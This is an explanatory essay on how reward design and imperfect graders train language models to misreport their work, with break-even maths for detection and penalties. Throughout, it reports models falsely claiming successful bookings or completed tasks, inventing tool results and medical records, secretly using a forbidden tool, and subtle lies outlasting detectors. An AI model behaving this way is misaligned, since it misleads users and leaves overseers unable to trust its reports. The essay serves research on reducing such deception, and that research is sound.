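Suppose an assistant books flights with a tool that works 70% of the time. The grader reads the assistant's report but never sees the tool's log. A booked flight is worth 1. A failed booking is worth 0 if the assistant admits the failure and −1 if it claims success, because the user then goes to the airport without a ticket.

The grader assigns an 80% probability to the claim "your flight is booked", so it scores the claim 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, whether or not the flight was booked. It accepts admissions of failure as true and scores them 0. After a failed tool call, the false claim therefore scores 0.6 more than the admission, so the reward gap D is 0.6.

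After a successful call, the assistant can also attach the airline's full booking record. The record lets the grader confirm that the call succeeded, but the user has to read it, which lowers the true return by 0.2, so the true return and the score are both 0.8. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | True return | Score | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no records | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.28 |
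| Always claims success, no records | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Honest, records after successes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Records after successes, false claims after failures | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |

Compared with the honest policy without records, always claiming success is deceptive inflation, and attaching records is overjustification. The policy that does both has the highest score and the lowest true return of the four.

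Lang and colleagues assume that what the grader sees depends only on the state of the world, so they leave out assistants that describe their own results. The booking example fits their mathematics if the report's text counts as part of that state.

### Trust and scepticism

In the examples Lang and colleagues analyse, an agent installs software and a person grades its work from a log. One task is to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean the installation failed and the error was hidden, or the agent never tried to install it. A grader who rarely suspects hidden failures scores this log above one that shows an error, so the agent learns to suppress errors.

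Another task is to install NumPy, a Python package that leaves no message in the log when the installation succeeds. A sceptical grader who sees an empty log suspects that the agent skipped the installation, so the agent learns to print a long log, even though the grader would prefer not to read one. If the grader is too trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation, because the grader takes an empty log as a sign of success. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of trust at which the agent switches between these behaviours. In small simulations, the agent switched at the predicted level in the CUDA task and in all but four settings of the NumPy task.

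Even a grader whose trust is exactly right doesn't solve the problem in the booking example. Suppose the assistant never attaches records and the grader's trust always matches the share of the assistant's claims that are true. If the assistant never lies, the grader trusts every claim, so the first lie would score 1. If the assistant claims success after every failed call, 70% of its claims are true and each one scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Admitting failure scores 0, so lying scores higher however often the assistant does it.

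Lang and colleagues point out that a grader who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would estimate the policy's average return correctly. That holds here too, since always claiming success is worth 0.40 on average and scores 0.40. But policy gradient compares individual outputs, and the grader scores true claims too low and false ones too high. After a failed call, a claim of success is false, so only the overscoring matters.

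A grader that distrusts claims accurately limits lying if the tool usually fails. Suppose the tool works 20% of the time. A claim that it worked scores 0 when only half of such claims are true, which happens when the assistant lies about a quarter of its failures. Training moves the rate of lying toward that share, whether it starts above or below it.

As false claims spread, users learn less from the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues measured this in their simulated marketplace with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0, when the assistant's claims have no association with what it knew, to 1, when the association is perfect. The value fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after.

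Another possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the grader can see, so that it can correct for the missing information. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the software tasks. The agent learned the best policy in three of them but still hid CUDA errors in the fourth. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the grader's choices can't show how much it would penalize the suppression.

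### Learning to lie about failed bookings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a task much like the booking example. A user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. The user sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and another copy of the same model simulated the users and rated the replies. In each round, the assistant talked to the simulated users, and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies from its best-rated conversations more likely and replies from its worst-rated ones less likely. The rounds continued, each starting from the newly trained model, until ratings stopped rising.

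KTO is not a policy gradient method, so the two-output law doesn't predict how fast it learns. Like those methods, though, it reinforces whatever the grader rates highly. Williams and colleagues found similar results in preliminary experiments with a different algorithm, and they attribute the problem to the feedback rather than to KTO.

Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the booking error, so it learned to stop mentioning it and to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it had never called the tool, or to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

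The assistant had seen the error message, so these claims can't be honest mistakes. The original model had been through safety training and behaved well in this task, but across the study harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The experiment shows that feedback from a grader who can't see a failure can teach a model to deny the failure. It can't show how often real users would give such feedback. A real traveller would eventually discover that there is no ticket, but the simulated users rated the model before they could find out. Still, a user doesn't have to be gullible to lack this information, whereas in another task the model learned to target a vulnerable 2% of users. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data helped more in some tasks than in others.

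### Showing the grader what happened

If missing information causes the deception, giving the grader that information should reduce it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the marketplace study, tested this. A simulated shopper asked an assistant about products, chose one or none, and rated the assistant. In the usual setup, the shopper gave the rating straight after the conversation. In the alternative, the shopper first learned how the purchase turned out, for example that a television lacked the 8K resolution the shopper had asked for.

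True value to the shopper was scored as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the average true value fell below zero. When the shopper knew the outcome, both rose and the average true value ended above zero.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because changing what the grader knew reversed the result. A second language model generated the outcomes, which could be wrong, but the assistant's words didn't influence them, so it couldn't earn a better rating by raising false hopes about the product. The method only helps with facts that the outcome reveals. For example, a shopper who never tries to use a feature may not discover that it is missing.

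In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate hidden actions from false reports about them. They trained three small models with GRPO to answer questions by searching the web. The models also had a tool that supplied the right answers, but the rules forbade using it. The reward depended on task success, not on how the model found the answer.

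The models used the forbidden tool in less than 1% of cases before training and in at least 99.7% after. In 5.2% to 14.6% of cases, depending on the model, they used the tool and presented the result as an ordinary web search.

Training strongly favoured cheating, but it didn't obviously favour lying about it. A right answer earned the same reward whether or not the model disclosed its source, so D = 0 between an open cheat and a concealed one. The false accounts became more common because the model cheated more often.

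Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. In a role-playing task, a model had to decide whether to confess a mistake or a hidden motive to a user, and a reward model graded the reply. Deception rose from 88.3% to 93.4% in Gemma-3-4B, but it fell from 80.9% to 76.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 69.0% to 30.9% in Qwen3-8B. A reward that ignores hidden behaviour can increase or reduce deception, depending on which visible replies the reward model scores well.

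### Invented reports from deployed models

Released models also make false claims about their own work. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length and uses tools. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, the research organisation Transluce found that o3 made up actions it claimed to have taken while solving tasks.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports agent logs in which lines such as "Dose found: None" are followed by a definite answer that no source supported. In the most serious cases, agents that couldn't obtain a document, such as a medical record, wrote one themselves, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and then analysed it as if it were the original.

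Newer agents do this too. In one *AgentDecept* run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX invented tool results and return numbers for an Amazon order after its requests failed. An agent in *DecepEval* noted that it didn't know whether a set of login credentials was still active, then reported that their revocation was complete.

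Developers have begun to report such behaviour in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Forkast, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes how the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when nobody had done that work.

The rates seem to be falling in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its coding work in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, as cited by Digital Applied (2026). In a later card, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

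### What these reports reveal about training

The booking and shopping experiments show that training can cause false reports, because the researchers chose the reward and watched the behaviour change. Nobody outside the companies knows which outputs earned reward when the released models were trained, so any link between those models' behaviour and their training is an inference.

An Interconnects article raises the possibility that training rewarded o3 for successful tool calls and that a fake call sometimes passed as a real one. This explanation fits the behaviour, and the error would be an exploitable false positive of the kind described earlier.

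Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, tasks beyond its abilities, such as working out by hand what a long piece of code would return. The model sometimes claimed to have done the work, though its written reasoning showed that it knew it hadn't. They argue that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, could lead to this behavior, but they also list other explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them.

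Some invented actions don't look like attempts to earn reward. Users have reported o3 claiming to have spent a weekend reading documents. A user would prefer an answer in 36 seconds, so it isn't obvious why a grader would reward the claim. The model may be imitating how people write about their work. *Why do models task game* also considers less sinister explanations for false claims of completion, such as a crude rule of thumb or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted.

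Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, provide evidence that habit matters. They had models call a tool that always returned an unusable result, such as a corrupted account balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given typical instructions, never answered dishonestly when the result came with an error status. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. That figure includes answers that just repeated the unusable text as if it were the value, which would fool few users.

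Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut dishonest answers across all types of failure from 14.10% to 0.87%. So the model could recognise nearly all the failures but didn't reliably report them unless instructed to. This could be because earlier training rarely rewarded reports of failure, or because the model had rarely seen such reports in any form. The study didn't train a model to distinguish between these explanations.

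The falling rates at Anthropic don't settle the matter either, because successive models differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Grading may well have contributed, but the card's summary doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

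### Credit, ignore or penalise

A grader that can't check a claim still has to score the output that contains it. Suppose a coding agent can add the sentence "I tested this on your data" to its report, and the grader has no log of the tests. The agent ran the test in 60% of cases. The grader could add 0.3 to the score for the sentence, leave the score unchanged, or subtract 0.3. In each case, the adjustment is the same whether the sentence is true or false.

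**If the grader credits the claim**, a report that includes it earns 0.3 more reward than one that omits it, whether or not the agent ran the test. This rewards agents that did run the test, but it also trains agents to make the claim about untested code. Once every report contains the claim, users learn nothing from it. The agent also loses a reason to test, because the claim earns just as much without the work. The simulated shoppers applied this rule when they rated the assistant before learning the outcome.

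**Ignoring the claim** leaves a reward gap of zero, so on average training makes neither true nor false claims more or less common. Honest claims survive, but so do any false ones that the model made before training. The rule can also be hard to follow, because a person who reads "I tested this" may trust the rest of the code more and score it higher without meaning to reward the claim.

A grader that ignores claims of success it can't check must also ignore admissions of failure it can't check. Suppose the booking grader ignores "your flight is booked" because it can't check it, but accepts "the booking failed" and deducts 0.5. The false claim earns no credit but still scores 0.5 more than the admission. According to Sethi and colleagues, the usual benchmarks for tool use avoid this gap because they score only whether the final answer is right. An invented account balance and an honest report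 of failure both get zero, unless the invented number happens to be correct.

**Penalising the claim** gives it a reward gap of −0.3, so training removes true claims along with false ones. An agent that really tested its code would score higher by not saying so, and the user would lose potentially useful information. If the grader penalises every statement it can't check, it also penalises "the tool returned an error", because it can't check that without the log. The model then learns not to report whether the tool worked.

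Exempting admissions of failure solves that problem but also exempts false excuses. Some of the dishonest answers Sethi and colleagues counted were refusals that cited a restriction that didn't exist. For example, an assistant said it had no access to account balances when it had a tool for looking them up. A user who can't see the tool's description can't tell such an excuse from an honest report of a limitation.

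Penalising unsupported claims also pushes the model to give evidence for its claims. If the agent can easily attach its test log, this is the best outcome, because the grader can check honest claims and still reward them. If evidence is hard to produce, the result is overjustification, as with the booking records. If the grader can't tell real evidence from invented evidence, the model can earn the reward by faking the log. The agents that wrote their own medical records already had the skills to do this.

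If a grader will never be able to check certain claims, ignoring them does the least damage to honest ones, provided the grader treats good and bad news alike. But ignoring claims can't teach a model to stop making false ones that it already makes. To teach that, the grader must sometimes find out which claims were true, for instance through audits.

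## Detection probability and penalty size

Suppose the grader of the database reports now checks some of them by restarting the server. It will catch some false claims of success and can give them a negative score instead of a zero. How often it must catch them for honesty to score higher on average depends on the size of the penalty and the score an honest report gets.

### The break-even point

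Let the detection probability *d* be the chance that the grader recognises a deceptive output and scores it as one. The output earns B if it slips through and −P if the grader catches it, so its average reward is

(1 − d)B − dP

If an honest output earns *h*, the reward gap is

D = B − h − d(B + P)

By the two-output law, deception becomes rarer when D is negative, which means when

d > (B − h) / (B + P)

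Suppose a successful deception earns 1 and an honest report of failure earns 0.2 in partial credit. Without a penalty, the grader must catch more than 80% of false claims for honesty to earn more on average. With a penalty of 1, it must catch more than 40%, and with a penalty of 9, more than 8%.

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to criminals in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Catching offenders costs much more than raising a fine, which makes it tempting to check rarely and punish heavily. A trainer faces the same temptation, because changing a penalty from −1 to −9 takes much less time than restarting servers.

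However, a penalty in training has no effect until the grader catches a sampled output, whereas the threat of a fine can deter someone who has never paid one. With a penalty of 9 and a detection probability of 10%, D is −0.2, so deception declines on average. But nine out of ten false claims still earn full reward, and the grader has a 35% chance of missing the first ten. If false claims are rare in the samples, training may reinforce them for some time before the grader catches one.

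The detection probability can also differ between deceptions. Suppose the grader catches 60% of crude false claims and 20% of subtle ones, and the model makes both equally often. The average detection probability is 40%, the break-even point for a penalty of 1. But D is −0.4 for the crude claims and +0.4 for the subtle ones, so training replaces the crude claims with subtle ones and the average detection probability falls. The penalty must exceed 3 to make the subtle claims decline as well. If the grader never catches some kind of deception, no penalty on detected deception can reduce it.

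Raising *h*, the reward for honesty, from 0.2 to 0.6 also lowers the break-even point from 80% to 40%, even with no penalty for deception. A penalty of 1 gives the same reduction. But with a higher *h*, the model has less to gain from attempting a difficult fix.

### False accusations

A grader that looks for deception will sometimes see it where there is none. For example, it might mistake an honest report of failure for a false excuse. If it accuses honest outputs at rate *a*, they earn (1 − a)h − aP on average, and the condition for deception to decline becomes

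d > [B − h + a(h + P)] / (B + P)

The right-hand side also equals a + (1 − a)(B − h)/(B + P). As P grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the threshold approaches *a*. So however large the penalty, the grader must catch deceptive outputs more often than it accuses honest ones. With a false-accusation rate of 5% and the same rewards as before, the threshold is 81% without a penalty, 43% with a penalty of 1, 12.6% with a penalty of 9 and 5.8% with a penalty of 99.

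These thresholds compare only lying with honesty, but a model can usually be evasive too. The database assistant could write "I have updated the setup code", which neither claims success nor admits failure. Suppose such reports earn 0 and the grader never penalises them. With 5% false accusations, a penalty above 3.8 makes an honest report earn less than 0 on average, which would teach the model to be evasive instead of honest. At a penalty of 3.8, the grader still has to catch about 21% of false claims. If it catches fewer, the trainer in this example can't compensate by increasing the penalty.

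### How group normalisation weakens large penalties

The break-even formula does not quite hold for GRPO, because the formula assumes that average rewards determine the direction of training. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A large penalty increases that standard deviation, so the division cancels some or all of the penalty.

For example, in a group of eight reports on a failed fix, seven might admit the failure and earn 0.2 each, while the eighth falsely claims success. If the grader misses the false claim, that report scores 1 and its normalised advantage is +2.65. If the grader catches it and the penalty is 1, the report's score is 1.05 below the group's average and the standard deviation is 0.40, so its advantage is −2.65. Raising the penalty to 9 leaves the advantage at −2.65, because the score is then 8.05 below average and the standard deviation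 is 3.04.

If seven outputs get the same reward and an eighth gets a different one, the eighth always has an advantage of √7 (about 2.65), either positive or negative. A deceptive claim that the grader misses therefore raises the probability of deception by as much as a caught one lowers it. The break-even detection probability for a lone deceptive output is 1/2, whatever the penalty.

If four of the eight reports claim success, the penalty has some effect. In the two-output model, the push towards deception is proportional to the total advantage of the deceptive outputs. If the grader misses all four, each gets +1, for a total of +4. If it catches one and the penalty is enormous, the caught claim gets −2.65. The difference between scores of 1 and 0.2 is negligible next to such a penalty, so the three missed claims get +0.38 each, the same as the honest reports. The total for the four claims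 is then only −1.51. Averaging over every possible number of catches gives a break-even detection probability of 24.8% for an unlimited penalty.

The table gives the break-even detection probability with and without the division by the standard deviation.

| Penalty | Without division | With division, one deceptive output in eight | With division, four deceptive outputs in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
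| 0 | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| 9 | 8% | 50% | 27% |
| Unlimited | approaches 0% | 50% | 25% |

In this example, the division helps deterrence when there is no penalty, because it magnifies the small loss when a claim is caught and scores 0 instead of 0.2. It makes deterrence much harder when the penalty is 9.

These figures assume that the grader catches each false claim independently, never accuses an honest report and gives all honest reports the same score. The last assumption is the least realistic. If honest outputs instead earn 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, their average is still 0.2, but a missed false claim stands out less because some honest outputs also score 1. The break-even point for one deceptive output in eight then falls to about 39% with an unlimited penalty. With no penalty it is 80%, the same as without the division.

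*TAR* (2026), a paper on training agents to use search tools sparingly, proves that group normalisation cancels the effect of a penalty's size when a group's outputs otherwise score the same, just as it cancels the effect of the size of a bonus for confident wording. The cancellation is not exact because GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only for very small penalties.

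A large penalty also reduces what the model learns from the other answers in the same group. If four right answers score 1 and four wrong ones score 0, their normalised scores are 2 apart. If one of the wrong answers is instead a detected deception that scores −9, the remaining right and wrong answers are only 0.31 apart, so the model learns about a sixth as much from that group about which honest answers were correct.

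Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick point out that the division changes the objective, while subtracting the average does not. In the example with one false claim and a penalty of 9, Dr. GRPO gives the claim an advantage of +0.70 if the grader misses it and −8.05 if the grader catches it. These average to zero at a detection probability of 8%, as in the original formula, regardless of how many outputs in the group are deceptive.

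The restored penalty makes updates more erratic, because most of its effect comes from a few very large advantages. Many trainers limit the size of each update for this reason. If the limit shrinks updates that contain a caught deception more than other updates, it weakens the penalty again.

### A trigger that fired half the time

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues partly tests detection without a penalty. They took the rule that accepted every output containing "python", which had made accuracy collapse, and applied it only some of the time, grading the other outputs correctly. The made-up Python results were nearly always wrong, so grading them correctly amounted to detecting them. The "python" outputs are a shortcut rather than a deception, but the same arithmetic applies to deceptive outputs.

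When the rule fired 80% of the time, learning was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy started to collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps and finished below that of the clean run. When the rule fired 50% of the time, neither model exploited it, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with a perfect grader.

This seems at first to contradict the break-even formula. Ordinary answers were right about 20% of the time at the start, so *h* was 0.2 and the break-even detection probability was 80%. When the rule fired half the time, wrong "python" outputs earned an average of 0.5, well above 0.2, so by the formula they should have spread.

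This is probably because *h* rose as the models learned the task, which shrank the reward gap, as it did for the trigger phrases. With the half-firing rule, "python" outputs had an advantage only until ordinary answers passed 50% accuracy. With the 80% rule, they kept it until ordinary answers passed 80%, so they had much more time to spread.

Partial detection also allows training to improve accuracy after an exploit has spread. When the rule always fires, right and wrong answers containing "python" both earn 1. When it fires 80% of the time, a right answer still earns 1 but a wrong one earns 0.8 on average, so training again favours right answers. This could explain why Qwen3-1.7B recovered. It also fits the results for the other exploitable errors, "Certainly" and near misses, where accuracy improved as the faulty rule fired less often.

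Making the faulty rule fire half the time instead of always reduced the reward gap but did not change the conditional advantage, which is calculated from a perfect grader's scores. Gupta and Joshi write that the model did not exploit the half-firing trigger because its conditional advantage was too low, but that can't be the reason.

### Penalties for guessing

Detecting deception requires information about how the model produced its output. A simpler rule, which needs only an answer key, penalises every wrong answer and gives 0 to "I don't know". This rule addresses the false certainty described earlier. An answer checker makes no error when it marks a lucky guess correct, but a model that learns to guess will mislead people who take an unhedged answer as a sign of knowledge.

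*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary right/wrong scoring always favours guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including abstaining, scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Even a 1% chance of being right therefore makes guessing better than abstaining. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

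"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact. Four of the ten use language models for at least part of the grading, and these graders can mark a wrong bluff as correct.

With a penalty of P for wrong answers, an answer earns p − (1 − p)P on average. This is positive when

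p > P / (1 + P)

The condition is the break-even formula with B = 1, h = 0 and a detection probability of 1 − p. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty to t/(1 − t) so that the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and 90% requires 9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.

Grading errors change these thresholds. The language-model judge mentioned earlier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If it applied a penalty of 1 to every answer it rejected, a wrong answer would earn −0.33 on average and a right one +0.68. Answering would then beat abstaining above about 33% confidence instead of 50%, which would encourage guessing. With a penalty of 9, false negatives would do the same harm as false accusations, because even an answer certain to be right would earn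 −0.62 on average and the best strategy would be never to answer.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

The cleanest test of penalty size is in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't weaken the penalty by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

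With no penalty, about 15% of answers were wrong and the model almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought wrong answers below 2%, and the model learned to abstain on roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. A penalty of 10 brought wrong answers below 1%, but a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything.

The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. Around step 80, the model was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. It could recover only because it still answered occasionally. If a model always abstains, every output in the group scores 0, which leaves no learning signal. With a penalty of 20, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 95% likely to be right, and the model may have stopped answering before it became that accurate.

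The trade-off was clearer with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on harder problems from the MATH dataset. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and answered only about 63% correctly. Compared with no penalty, it lost about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if the trainer chose a large penalty just to be safe.

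In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for errors. They used ordinary GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with retrieved documents, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table adds to their results the confidence above which answering earns more than abstaining. The first row shows the model's results before training.

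| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results are in the direction the thresholds predict. When abstaining scored no better than being wrong, the model stopped abstaining. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, that model was wrong nearly every time, while the model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining declined to answer 84.5% of them.

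Without retrieved documents, training with right/wrong scoring raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of wrong answers from 48.1% to 64.5%, while the three-way reward lowered it to 8.7%. However, the three-way reward also lowered the share of right answers from 30.6% to 24.9%.

Because Wei and colleagues used GRPO, the size of their penalty mattered only on questions where the group contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty's size, so a penalty of 0.1 would have taught the model to abstain just as strongly as a penalty of 10. If right answers are rare in a group that has all three, a larger penalty puts the abstentions further above the average, so training reinforces them more.

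*TIAR* (2026) describes a related side effect of the shared average. Giving a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions raises the group's average score, which reduces the advantage of the rare right answers, the ones the model most needs to learn from. For example, if the reward for abstaining is 1 minus twice the model's estimated accuracy, abstaining earns 0.6 on a question the model gets right 20% of the time. In a test of this reward, accuracy was 0.76% lower than with a fixed reward of 0, while a measure of how well the model chose when to abstain improved by only 0.15%.

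### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into each question's instructions, so that the same model can abstain more or less often as required. Announcing a penalty seems to have little effect by itself. Mohamadi and colleagues gave instructions of this kind, with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer, to eleven frontier models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when their error rates were above 10% and they would have scored better by never answering.

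Training with announced penalties has not worked well either. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used Kalai's rule to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics. They drew a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each prompt and gave it to the model. The model learned to refuse more often, but the stated threshold had little effect on its refusals. It refused too many questions even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

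The choice of thresholds may have contributed to this. If *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average penalty, t/(1 − t), is infinite, because the penalties are very large when *t* is close to 1. Without group normalisation, a model that ignored the stated threshold would therefore do best by refusing every question it wasn't certain about. Wu and colleagues used GRPO, which limits the effect of the largest penalties, but the pressure to refuse remains.

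Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar problem with a much smaller range of penalties. When they drew the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and included it in the prompt, abstention varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the difference was 34 points. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model told the penalty. The changing penalty seems to have acted partly as noise during training.

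### Rewarding accurate confidence

A more reliable approach is to have the model state its confidence and to score that number as well as the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

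v − (q − v)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², so an answer that is right with probability *p* earns

2pq − q²

on average. This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. If its best guess is right half the time, claiming certainty earns 0 on average and stating 50% earns 0.25. The reward gap for false certainty is −0.25, so a judge would have to add a bonus of more than 0.25 for sounding certain to make it pay.

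Wu and colleagues derived the same formula from Kalai's penalties. They calculated the reward a model would get at each threshold if it answered when its stated confidence was above the threshold and abstained otherwise. After rescaling the penalties so that none was unlimited, they averaged the rewards over all thresholds and got 2vq − q², which is the RLCR reward. The model thus gets feedback about every threshold at once, instead of having to respond to a different one announced in each prompt.

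Damani and colleagues show that some rules for rewarding accurate confidence, such as the logarithmic score, can reward deliberate errors when combined with a reward for right answers. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Stating 50% confidence earns 0.5 for correctness on average and loses 0.69 through the logarithmic score, which totals −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever the best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty for inaccurate confidence is never more than 1.

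Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. With right/wrong scoring, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37, and accuracy was 63.0%. With RLCR, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%.

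The improvement was smaller on six other datasets, where the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with right/wrong scoring and 0.21 after RLCR. Part of the benefit came from asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, but the reward mattered more. On HotpotQA, adding this analysis to the model trained with right/wrong scoring reduced its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had a gap of 0.09 even without it.

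Wu and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the gap was 0.032 after confidence training and 0.223 after right/wrong training, and accuracy was slightly higher with confidence training. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions unlike anything in the model's training, confidence training reduced the gap from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still large for a model that answered only about 6% of the questions correctly.

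They also tried to get a separate confidence for each step of a solution, even though the grader checked only the final answer. One method scored the product of all the steps' confidences, which can reward overconfidence about each step. Ten steps at 80% confidence multiply to 11%, which looks well calibrated for a solution that is probably wrong, but a reader would see ten claims each marked as probably correct. Scoring only the lowest confidence worked better, reducing the gap for individual steps from 0.31 to 0.26. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as after its answer.

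Neither approach is clearly better for a model that has to decide whether to answer. When Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two on MATH, a model trained with a fixed penalty did as well as an RLCR-style model when scoring did not penalize errors, and better when it did. But if a model states its confidence, users can choose a threshold after training, whereas a fixed penalty requires training a new model for each threshold.

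All of these rewards depend on the grader recognising wrong answers. With a faulty grader, the Brier reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance that the grader will accept the answer. If the database assistant's grader accepts 90% of false claims of success, the reward trains the assistant to say it is 90% sure that a failed fix works.

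## Training with imperfect detectors and occasional audits

In the break-even formula, the detection probability is fixed. Since 2025, several groups have trained models against detectors of varying accuracy, and the detectors often caught a smaller share of deceptive outputs as the models changed. Auditing randomly chosen outputs to find their true labels avoids this problem but costs more per output.

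### A lie detector in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a lie detector could keep a model honest when its graders prefer lies. They built a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations, each with one true answer and one that contradicts facts in the model's instructions. In one conversation, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

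The detector is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, using true labels. They varied its hit rate, the share of lies it flags, by changing how suspicious an answer had to look before the detector flagged it. Flagged answers went to a simulated expert who marks down lies, and the rest went to a cheap simulated labeller who prefers them. The reward was 2 for a missed lie, 1 for a true answer and −1 for a caught lie.

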